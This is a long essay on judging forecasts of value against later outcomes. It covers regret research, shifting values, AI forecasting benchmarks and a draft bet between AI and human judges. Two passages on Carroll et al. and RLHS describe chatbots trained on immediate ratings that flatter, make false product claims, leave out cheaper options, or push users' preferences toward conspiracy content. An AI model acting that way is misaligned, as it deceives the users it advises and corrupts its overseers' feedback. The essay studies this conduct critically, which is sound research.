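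Cancer patients also report less regret when their doctors show more empathy, according to research cited in *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* suggests that personality, income and general health may strongly affect regret. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, surveyed 2,534 Italian students and found more regret among those who preferred a rational style of decision-making. If people who decide carefully regret more because they think harder about what might have been, low regret is weak evidence that a decision was good.

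Random assignment can solve part of this problem by evening out personalities between the groups. A difference in average regret must then come from the treatments or from something that accompanies them, such as a more sympathetic team of doctors. Randomisation can't show whether regret is the right thing to compare. An adviser who promised that patients would be glad of their choice should accept regret as a test, but one who promised longer or healthier lives has reason to object.

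### Values then or values later

Whoever gives the verdict, the organiser also has to choose whether to judge a forecast by the values people held when it was made or by those they hold when it resolves. Suppose a violinist asks which treatment will best preserve the use of her hands. Her adviser recommends one, and it works. Five years later she has lost interest in music and wishes she had chosen the treatment with fewer side effects. Calling the advice wrong would be unfair, because the adviser answered the question she asked.

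The main argument for using the earlier values is that the decision was supposed to serve them and the adviser could find out what they were. An organiser can also record them in advance by asking the violinist how much she would value each of several described outcomes. The record will omit outcomes that nobody thought to describe.

The argument for judging by later values is that people learn, so those who look back may have better reasons for their values. They are also often the ones who live with the results. In Overcoming Bias' *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, Robin Hanson proposes a version of his plan to pay future historians for evaluations. Authors who feel neglected would pay for a chance that historians will decide how much attention their work deserved. Hanson favours having the historians use their own values, partly because this is probably easier than judging by ours.

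Judging by later values may be easier for historians, but it makes forecasting harder. Suppose everyone agrees on what two plans will lead to, plan A is better by today's values, and there is a 40% chance that values will shift enough to favour plan B. A forecaster should then give A only a 60% chance of being judged better. A reader can't tell from that forecast whether the doubt is about the plans' effects or about future values. A forecaster could also beat everyone else by being good at predicting how values will change.

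One of Hanson's readers objected that later judges may be biased towards whatever happened, because winning ideas gain status and people who grow up with the results tend to admire the winners. The reader doubted that a loyalist who argued against American independence in the 1700s would get a fairer hearing today than at the time. Another reader replied that some biases do fade, so later judges may still be fairer than an author's contemporaries. Hanson suggests repeating his trial evaluations of old work after a decade or two. Comparing the two rounds would show how much such verdicts change, but not whether they improve.

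### When the choice changes the judge

The decision being judged can also change people's values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem for AI systems that influence their users. The standard mathematical model of decision-making scores every step by one fixed set of preferences. Their extension of this model lets a person's preferences change, including in response to the system's actions.

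In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He scores the first viewing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later viewing at +100. Over three viewings the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that adds up Bob's scores as they occur will show him the theories, while one that uses only his initial preferences will not.

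Following a person's initial preferences can also lead to bad results. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but will hate it if he becomes one. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

These examples have an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to settle a forecast by asking the person afterwards:

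| | Later verdict if the AI system acts | Later verdict if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, shown conspiracy theories | Glad that it acted | Glad that it did nothing |
| Derek, urged to become a poet | Wishes it had done nothing | Wishes it had acted |

Bob will approve of whichever option the system chose and Derek will disapprove of it, so neither man's later verdict shows which option was better. A forecast that Bob will be satisfied, or that Derek will not be, comes true either way.

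Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences count, such as the initial ones, the final ones, those held at each moment, or those the person would have developed without the AI system. They find that every rule either encourages influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system can do very little. The rule that uses final preferences is a particular concern because it resembles a common way of training language models, in which people rate finished answers. This training can reward a model for winning over the raters by flattery or by hiding information.

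We can't identify the right rule mathematically. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's example also fit cases where the influence seems desirable, such as when someone dislikes the first few lessons of a course but is later glad to have taken it. The pattern of scores is the same in both, and we approve of the course but disapprove of the conspiracy theories because of what they are.

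One of the eight rules accepts a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. An organiser could adapt this rule by resolving a bet only when the earlier and later values give the same winner, and otherwise returning the stakes. That would prevent anyone from winning by changing the judge's values. But it would also cancel many of the most important bets, because decisions about education, religion, careers or children often change what people value.

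Over longer periods, decisions also affect who exists to judge them. Kahane points out in *History and Persons* that even small changes in history would alter who meets whom and when they conceive children. Most people alive today would not exist without past wars and plagues. About 131 million children are born every year, so a different policy would soon have led to a different population.

Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that we need not be glad of past disasters even if we owe our existence to them. He thinks we should wish the Holocaust had never happened, even if we would then never have been born, though we can still be glad that we exist, given that it did happen. He also argues that people who actually lived have a claim on our concern that merely possible people do not have. He compares three histories. In the actual history, which has a value of 1, people live through a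 tragedy. In the second, with a value of 7, the same people are spared it. In the third, with a value of 12, they never exist, and other people have even better lives. Someone who cares only about total value will prefer the third history, but someone who cares about the people who actually suffered will prefer the second.

This matters for a panel that meets in a hundred years to judge one of today's policies. If the opposite policy had been chosen, different people would sit on the panel and look back on a different population. On Kahane's view, each panel could reasonably give special weight to the people in its own history, so two panels could endorse opposite policies without either making a mistake. He limits this by giving the most weight to the worst suffering and by accepting that total value must count for something. A panel born after a terrible war should therefore still condemn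 the war. Its preference for its own history over another that was about equally good would be much weaker evidence of which policy was better.

### Can experience correct a valuation?

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that living through an outcome could show that an earlier valuation was mistaken. On his view, when we judge something good, we are partly predicting that we will still find it worth having once we know what it involves and what we have to give up for it. We therefore test the judgement by acting on it.

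This fits many ordinary cases. A couple retire to a quiet village because they value peace above company, and after a year they badly miss their friends. Part of their mistake was factual, since they had expected more visitors. But even if they had predicted the number of visits exactly, they might not have known how much loneliness would matter to them. Their new valuation seems better than the old one because they now understand something they had only imagined.

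But experience changes the person judging as well as informing them. Suppose the couple stay for ten years and come to dislike crowds. They now say the village was the right choice, but they might have said the same of a city after ten years there, so their approval may show only that they have adapted.

Research on colostomies, in which a surgeon diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, suggests that people who have lived with the same condition can judge it differently. In 2006 Dylan Smith, Peter Ubel and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed rated life with one as worse than people who still had one did. The current patients may have adapted and forgotten how good life was before, or the former patients may have misremembered how bad life with a colostomy was. An organiser would get a different answer from each group, and neither is obviously the right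 one to ask.

The organiser can sometimes separate learning from a change of taste. If the couple can say what they learned, the organiser can tell other people considering the same move. If those people then change their valuations before moving, the couple's experience produced information that others can use. If only people who have lived in the village come to prefer it, either they know something that words can't convey or village life has changed their tastes, and asking them again won't show which.

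### What waiting adds

If a later verdict is itself a judgement of value, people can ask whether it is correct. Waiting for another verdict leads to a regress, because they can ask the same question about that one. A bet can end the regress by stipulating whose verdict counts, but the result then shows who predicted that verdict, not necessarily who was right.

Ann and Ben, the two advisers on the operation, show how much of a forecast waiting can test. Both gave the operation a value of 70. Ann valued success at 100, and Ben valued it at 200. Suppose the operation succeeds and a panel values the result at 150. Both forecasts were 80 too low, but the gap has two parts:

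forecast − verdict = (forecast − adviser's own value for what happened) + (adviser's own value for what happened − verdict)

| | Forecast − verdict | Due to facts and luck | Due to values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 70 − 150 = −80 | 70 − 100 = −30 | 100 − 150 = −50 |
| Ben | 70 − 150 = −80 | 70 − 200 = −130 | 200 − 150 = +50 |

Nobody could know the figures for facts and luck until the operation was over. If it had failed, and everyone had valued failure at 0, those figures would have been +70 for both advisers. But if the panel would always have valued success at 150, the organiser could have found the figures for values before the operation by describing a successful result and asking the panel to value it.

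Waiting therefore shows which outcome occurred. It also reveals details nobody thought to describe beforehand, such as a patient's unexpected return to work, and it may teach the panel something about what the outcome is like. All of this can improve the verdict. But if Ann's judgement still differs from the panel's after she has heard everything the panel has learned, that gap would remain if the panel met again in ten years.

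The regress causes little trouble when every seriously proposed standard gives the same answer. If one treatment leaves patients alive and free of pain and the other kills them slowly, nobody needs to choose between survival, a panel and the patients' own reports, or between this year's values and the next decade's. The choice of standard decides the result in cases like the wealth gap on Ehrlich's list, where people can agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the world got worse.

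## What happened when AI judgements were checked against outcomes?

Researchers can check AI judgements most easily where nobody disputes the standard. In a machine-learning contest, for instance, the organisers decide in advance how to score a program, and anyone can change the program, rerun it and see whether the score went up.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five AI models to predict the effect of such changes. The researchers started from working programs for eight past contests, with tasks such as estimating New York taxi fares and recognising dog breeds. Three of the models proposed and coded changes, half meant to raise the score and half to lower it. All five models predicted the new score for each change, given the task, the existing program and its score,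 the proposal and the new code. After excluding failures, Bansal and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of 269 changes.

This design avoids two of the usual obstacles. The program had a score with and without each change, so the counterfactual was known. The results did not exist until the team produced them, so no model could have learned them in training.

| Model | Predicted the right direction | R² |
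|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 |

R² measures how closely the predicted changes follow the actual ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (along a straight line). For comparison, always answering "worse" would have been right up to 57% of the time, because about 43% of the proposals improved the score. The team ran each change only once, so some of the errors are due to luck in training, and nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would have done.

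An R² of 0.49 is quite useful for choosing between ideas. If predictions and results follow a bell curve, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest will on average have √0.49, or 70%, of the best idea's advantage over the average idea. For Kimi K3 the figure is 36%.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates large changes. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But an ideal forecaster with limited information would also underestimate large changes, because the largest results are partly surprises. Someone choosing an idea needs to know how large the result tends to be after a given prediction. The slope of that relationship is R² divided by the slope they report, or 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of one standard deviation, the average gain should therefore be about 0.8. The same calculation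 gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other models, so the predictions were somewhat too large for this purpose. Bansal and colleagues say that language models also overestimate effects in social science experiments.

Accuracy varied greatly between contests. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another, and even Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.94 to 0.39. All eight contests were small machine-learning problems, so a good record on one kind of decision may be poor evidence about a similar-looking one. The models did not favour their own proposals. On average, they rated their own ideas only 0.01 standard deviations higher than the other models did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08), which is reassuring for anyone who wants an AI system to choose among its own ideas.

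Training on past results may improve such predictions. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, gave a small model a research goal and two ideas, and asked it which would do better on a benchmark. It was right 20.13% of the time before they trained it on such pairs and 77.1% afterwards. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the low first score may be due more to answers in an unusable form than to bad judgement. If so, the model's judgement improved by closer to 27 points than 57.

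### Research ideas before and after the work

Bansal and colleagues did not ask human researchers to make the same predictions, but a different experiment suggests that experts also find this kind of forecast hard. In an earlier study, experts on language technology rated research ideas from other experts and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and scored the AI system's ideas higher. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had researchers carry out 43 of the ideas, 19 written by people and 24 by the AI system.

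Forty-three recruited researchers each received a randomly chosen idea on a topic they preferred. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight expert reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from, and each project received four or five reviews. The table gives average scores out of 10.

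| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher overall than the human ideas before the work and 0.6 points lower after it. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once, so the experiment shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

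People gave all of these ratings and the AI system only wrote ideas, so the experiment tests human forecasts of value. The early scores mostly correlated only weakly with the later ones, and for excitement about the AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Some of this is due to disagreement between reviewers, since different people usually gave the early and later scores.

Si and colleagues looked for explanations in the reviewers' comments. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers rated them on the assumption that they would succeed. One wrote that a paper would be worth accepting at any conference if the experiments worked, but that this was hard to predict. Afterwards, reviewers could see the results, and they noticed faults they had overlooked, such as weak comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. Six AI ideas had also included evaluation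 by people, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

A reviewer who assumes that a project will succeed rates its best outcome instead of forecasting its value. Suppose a project deserves an 8 if its method works and a 2 if it doesn't, and has a 40% chance of working. The forecast should be 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. This mistake favours ideas that sound impressive but seldom work. The AI ideas may have been of this kind. However, all the ideas were about prompting language models, and newer systems may propose better ones.

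### What the company did next

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) introduced Gold-50, a benchmark of 50 real product and policy decisions that companies made between 2015 and 2024. A model reads documents about a planned change and recommends one of five actions. The recommendation counts as correct if it matches what eventually happened.

| Label | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | The change went ahead as announced and stayed | Apple removes the iPhone's headphone jack |
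| Revise | The company changed or reversed it after the reaction | Patreon shifts payment fees to supporters |
| Delay | The company moved the date, then generally went ahead | Samsung launches the Galaxy Fold |
| Segment | Two groups ended up with different rules | Meta blocks news in Canada |
| Mitigate | The company kept the change but added safeguards | Apple sells AirTag tracking devices |

Each of the five labels applies to ten cases, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Khedar and colleagues, who work at PayPal, tested the models with two versions of the instructions. The longer version defined the labels and discouraged hedging.

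| Model | Original instructions | With labels defined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B, with further training | 62% | 78% |

The models hadn't changed, so the first column is a poor guide to their judgement. Sonnet 5 answered "mitigate" in 36 of the 50 cases without the definitions and in 16 with them. "Mitigate" means going ahead with some extra safeguards, which is sensible advice about almost any product, so without the definitions the models may have been giving advice when the scoring required a forecast. In a smaller test on 11 cases, the same version of Qwen got none right with one set of instructions and eight with another.

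The ranking in the second column is not reliable either. Sonnet 5's 80% has a 95% interval from 67% to 89%, and Qwen did not differ significantly from the other three once the labels were defined. In another session under nominally identical conditions, Opus 4.8 scored 80% instead of 68%.

Khedar and colleagues built the benchmark to test a system that simulates how the public will react to a change. The complete system scored only 14% to 40%, depending on the models inside it, and recommended "mitigate" in 62–80% of cases. The team also ran a more controlled comparison, giving four models either the title of the decision alone or the title and the simulated reaction. Adding the reaction raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, just short of the 6 points the team had decided in advance would count as helping. GPT-5.2 gained 20 points and Opus 4.8 lost 4.

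Khedar and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their labels. They assigned the labels in a single pass, so nobody knows how often a second person would have chosen differently. Opus 4.8, one of the models they tested, also helped assign them, so it may have received credit for repeating its own reading of a case.

A more basic limitation is that the benchmark doesn't test whether a decision was good. Khedar and colleagues say its labels record what happened, not what would have been best. Suppose a streaming service raises its price for everyone and earns an extra $5 million, but would have earned an extra $8 million by exempting students. The increase stays in place, so the correct label is "ship". An adviser who recommended "segment" gave more profitable advice but gets no credit.

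A company can also abandon a good change because a small group complains loudly, or keep a harmful one because its customers have nowhere else to go. To score well on Gold-50, a model must predict which pressures companies give in to. That skill is useful for an adviser, but a model could predict companies' reactions well and still recommend poor decisions. If companies began to follow such a model's recommendations, a recommendation to delay would often cause a delay, and the model's score would rise without any improvement in its advice.

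### When the model may already know the answer

Opus 4.8 chose the right label for 84% of the cases when given only their titles. Some titles in the published list give the answer away. For example, the label for "Cyberpunk 2077 — Postpone the April 2020 Release" is "delay". If the models received the same titles, they did not need to forecast those cases.

Even with neutral titles, training leakage would have remained a problem. All 50 episodes are public and took place before the developers released these models, so the training data probably included the outcomes of many of them. Khedar and colleagues checked that their own additional training data contained none of the cases, but that check doesn't cover what the underlying models had already learned. They also found that the simulated reactions included 67–90% of the concerns the public had raised in 16 of the cases, but a model could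 have remembered those concerns.

Leakage can reverse a ranking as well as raise scores. Suppose one model has memorised the outcomes of half the cases and forecasts 60% of the others correctly. It will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%. A second model has memorised a fifth of the outcomes and forecasts 70% of the others correctly, so it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%. The first model ranks higher, but the second would forecast next year's outcomes more accurately.

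Paleka and co-authors described several less obvious forms of leakage in 2025. If a tester limits a model's web search to pages published before a certain date, some of those pages will have been updated since, and the search engine may rank them using information about what later turned out to matter. The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects forecasting questions that already have an answer, and one of them asks whether something will happen before 2030. The answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a "no" until 2030. A model's stated training cutoff is also not fully reliable, since developers may add newer material in later stages of training.

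When a model forecasts value, later opinions can also leak in through its training data, as later events can. A model trained on years of commentary about the removal of the headphone jack has learned what reviewers and customers came to think of it. If a tester asks how good that outcome was, the model can repeat the common opinion without evaluating the outcome. Describing outcomes that nobody has written about, including invented ones, is a safer way to test valuation.

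The most reliable way to ensure that a model doesn't already know the outcomes is to store dated forecasts about the future, but this requires waiting, and a newer model may have replaced the old one by then. A faster method is to take a model whose training data ended on a known date, cut off its web access, and ask about decisions whose outcomes came later. But if the data ended four months ago, only outcomes that appear within four months are available, which excludes most of what matters about a merger or a school reform. Bansal and colleagues instead produced new outcomes using old contests, though the models may have remembered which methods did well in them. Producing new outcomes suits experiments that take minutes and cost little.

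### Forecasting plain events

Forecasting tournaments avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their probabilities. In September 2026, an AI system was reported to have won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus. The win makes it hard to argue that AI systems are still far behind the best human forecasters, but it doesn't show that they are now better, since luck can decide the order of closely matched forecasters over one season. Longer-running comparisons have other weaknesses, such as the two-year-old human forecasts that Hatch complained about.

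Such results test only the probabilities in a forecast of value, because the scoring doesn't cover the values. They are only partial evidence even about the probabilities, because most tournament questions don't compare options. A system could forecast next year's unemployment rate well by following recent trends and still predict poorly how much a tax cut would change it.

Even small errors in probability can change the advice. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2025 technical report which found that language models tend to move their probabilities towards 50% on yes-or-no questions. In the example of Ann's patient, a successful operation was worth 100 and the drug was worth 80. If the true chance of success is 90%, the operation is worth 90, more than the drug. A model that gives the outcomes the same values as Ann but puts the chance at 75% will value the operation at 75 and recommend the drug.

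### Advice that pleases at first

Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Someone who rates advice as soon as a conversation ends must guess how following it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much harm this does and tested a remedy called hindsight simulation, in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

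In the main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products. The chatbot has the price and eight features of each product, but the customer has to ask for this information. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price. Two other settings use the same scheme for choosing a restaurant and an online course.

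Liang and colleagues defined the customer's "true utility" as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase does not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement ÷ the price paid

For example, if two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 1,438 ÷ 1,860, or 0.77.

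Liang and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy, and said which service it preferred. They collected 10,000 comparisons in each setting to train smaller Llama models as advisers. In one condition, the simulated customer gave its preference straight after the decision. In the other, it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The table shows the shopping results for two common training methods, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

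| Training method | When feedback was given | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. No purchase can score below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to buy nothing. The trained chatbots made false claims, such as saying a television had 8K resolution when its listing didn't specify one. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern. Satisfaction rose and utility fell under immediate feedback, but utility improved when customers learned the outcome before giving feedback.

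The remedy works because the simulator produces the outcome without using the chatbot's claims. A chatbot that exaggerates can still win the sale, but the customer then finds out the product is unsuitable, so exaggerating no longer earns a better rating. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work. When Liang and colleagues used the small adviser's own model as the simulator, utility under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when they used the larger model.

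In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, and it met her requirement. Its true utility was 770 ÷ 950, or 0.81, but a customer who learns only about the product she bought can't compare it with the cheaper one, so she has no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which the rater receives full information about the outcome, which can reveal such omissions.

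They also calculate how much a rater can miss by looking only a limited number of steps ahead. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a single step can vary by at most *R*, then ignoring everything after step *N* changes the difference between two plans by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a largest possible difference of 10. The result is useful only if later consequences count for less. If they count equally, there is no such limit, and an unseen disaster in step 51 matters as much as one in step 1.

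Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Each person had one of ten shopping tasks with an assigned requirement, asked one of the chatbots about the products, and received answers it had generated beforehand. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the product.

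| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost equal, but after the outcome the second chatbot was more than a point ahead. The first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback had no detectable correlation with true utility.

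This is strong evidence that early satisfaction can be a bad forecast of value, but it comes from an artificial setting. Participants didn't spend their own money, take a television home or shop for their own requirements. Liang and colleagues also wrote the utility formula, which includes several value judgements. It treats an unsuitable purchase as exactly as bad as the best purchase is good, which is too harsh if the shop gives refunds, and it ignores everything about a product except its price and one requirement. However, the comparison between the chatbots doesn't depend on that formula, because participants' later ratings and their decisions to return products favour the same chatbot.

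Llama-3.1-70B, acting as the simulated customer, gave high satisfaction ratings to advice that usually led to a bad purchase, so replacing human raters with a model would not have exposed the problem. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and in every scenario the majority preferred the same shop's service as the model did. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since a model that matched the majority 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

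### Prediction, valuation or both

Few of these tests could have shown that a judge's values were mistaken, because the testers had usually decided beforehand how valuable each outcome was.

| Test | Whose judgement | What it could test |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to machine-learning programs | AI models | Prediction |
| Pairs of research ideas | An AI model | Prediction |
| Gold-50 | AI models | Prediction of what companies do |
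| Forecasting tournaments | AI systems and people | Prediction |
| Satisfaction with a chatbot's advice | An AI model and people | Mostly prediction, since the customer's goal was fixed |
| Preference between two shops | An AI model compared with people | Both, but without an outcome |
| Research ideas before and after the work | Human experts | Both, combined in one score |

None of these tests compared the value an AI system put on a real outcome with the value people put on it. The ratings of research ideas come closest to testing a complete forecast of value against real results, but the judges were human. A single score also can't show whether a reviewer misjudged the chance of success or how much success would be worth.

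## How could a bet on AI and human judges be written so that it resolves?

The organiser of a bet could make the comparison those tests left out by asking an AI system and people to forecast the same results and later to value them. In 2023, Barnett offered to bet on his claim but didn't set terms. Good terms are hard to write because people would have to settle the bet by judgement, and some earlier bets of that kind led to long disputes.

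### How judged bets have ended

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that by June 2025 an AI system could draw scenes that combine several details correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. A model would get ten tries at each of five prompts, one of which asked for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if the model drew at least three scenes correctly "in every particular". If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

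Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he was lenient about a robot that looked little like a farmer. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings of AI output, asked ten raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. The raters split five to five on whether a llama had a bell on its tail and rejected the pictures for the other three prompts, and Alexander then agreed to wait.

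In January 2024 Surge AI's raters passed a newer model on two prompts. Chen writes in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that their biggest complaint about one set of pictures was that the basketballs looked more orange than red. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of a win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction" at 90%, but that did not happen. Alexander later tried and failed to reach Chen about another model. In June 2025 a version of ChatGPT drew all five scenes correctly, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes his broader claim.

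The bet ended because it had a fixed date and a named judge. Nobody settled how red a basketball must be, but the pictures became good enough that the question stopped mattering. That is unlikely to happen in a bet between two closely matched judges.

A bet can also go unresolved because the facts stay in dispute. In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. UnHerd explained that the period expired without a winner because nobody had established whether COVID came from a laboratory. Rees (2021), in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, discussed whether it was time to decide the bet. It was placed on Long Bets, a site where opponents stake money for charity. Under the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, the two sides can settle a bet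 by agreement, and the foundation adjudicates if they can't. Agreement is easier when a published number decides the result. According to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Warren Buffett's opponent in a bet on share prices and hedge funds conceded early.

The closest precedent for betting on a later verdict is a bet that Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* in August 2026. He won $250,000 because two years of new evidence had not moved polls of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, towards a laboratory origin for COVID. He had kept the terms secret to avoid biasing the resolution. He admits betting at least as much on people rarely changing their minds as on the evidence about COVID. Anyone who bets on a later verdict can likewise win by understanding the judges better than the question.

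Forecasting sites disagree about who should give such verdicts. On Manifold, whoever creates a question decides how it resolves, as its founders James, Stephen and Austin explain. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* excludes from its rankings any question that only the creator can judge, unless the creator doesn't bet on it and can provide concrete evidence. According to *Question Writing*, Metaculus gives question authors no say in resolution and rejects most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. For a few important questions, Metaculus appoints a Resolution Council of one or more named people, and can replace a member who becomes unavailable. A bet on judges of value needs a council like that, though the council would need far more than 15 minutes to resolve it.

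### A draft of the bet

The AI side claims that Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model in the machine-learning experiments, is about as reliable as an experienced grant reviewer at judging which of two funded projects will prove more valuable. The human side denies this.

1. At least 20 funders list every grant of $20,000 to $200,000 that they make in one year. The organiser pairs projects at random within each funder and field, with budgets within a factor of two, and uses each project once. She then draws 650 pairs at random.
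2. Once the funder has committed the money, each judge says which project's results the panel will value more highly in two years, and with what probability.
3. The human judge is a paid reviewer with at least three years' experience in the field. The organiser draws one for each pair from a pool of 100, allows 45 minutes and pays a bonus for correct answers.
4. The AI judge is one exact version of the model with fixed instructions. It answers five times, and its median probability counts.
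5. Both judges see the same applications and budgets. Neither has web access or other tools.
6. A third party seals the forecasts until the panel has finished.
7. After two years, researchers who have not seen the forecasts describe each project's results in two pages, leaving out names, prizes and press coverage.
8. Seven evaluators, none of them forecasters, read the descriptions and vote separately on which results are more valuable and whether the gap is very large. They work in supervised sessions without AI tools.
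9. The panel rules on every pair where the judges disagreed and on a random quarter of the rest.
10. The organiser subtracts the reviewers' rate of agreement with the panel from the model's and calculates a 95% range for the difference. The AI side wins if the whole range is above −5 percentage points, and the human side wins if it is all below zero. Otherwise the organiser returns the stakes.
11. The AI side can't win if the model chose wrongly in more than three-quarters of the disputed pairs with a very large gap.
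12. The bet is void if the reviewers agree with the panel on fewer than 60% or more than 90% of pairs, if a second panel gives the same answer as the first on fewer than 70 of 100 disputed pairs, or if more than a tenth of the disputed pairs drop out. A side that opens the forecasts or contacts the panel loses.

### Why these cases and judges

Both projects in a pair receive money, so people can observe both results without having to estimate a counterfactual. But this narrows the question, because the judges compare what the two projects achieved, which may include things that would have happened without the grant. The judges also see only funded projects, so they get no credit for spotting hopeless applications.

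The choice of human judge can decide the result. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 78% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* reports an older contest in which the median forecast of a group of professionals was more accurate than each of the 32 AI systems that answered enough questions. A typical individual from that group would have been easier to beat. The draft uses single reviewers because Barnett's claim was about individuals, not committees, and it uses experienced reviewers because they are the people a funder would otherwise ask. Someone testing a stronger claim can use the majority of three reviewers instead. Using lay people would make the bet easier for the AI side to win and less useful to a funder.

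The AI side should write the model's instructions, because it has the most to gain from good ones. It can test them on older grants but must finalise them before it sees the 650 pairs. Clearer instructions raised one model's score on Gold-50 from 46% to 80%, so a human side that wrote the instructions could win by writing bad ones.

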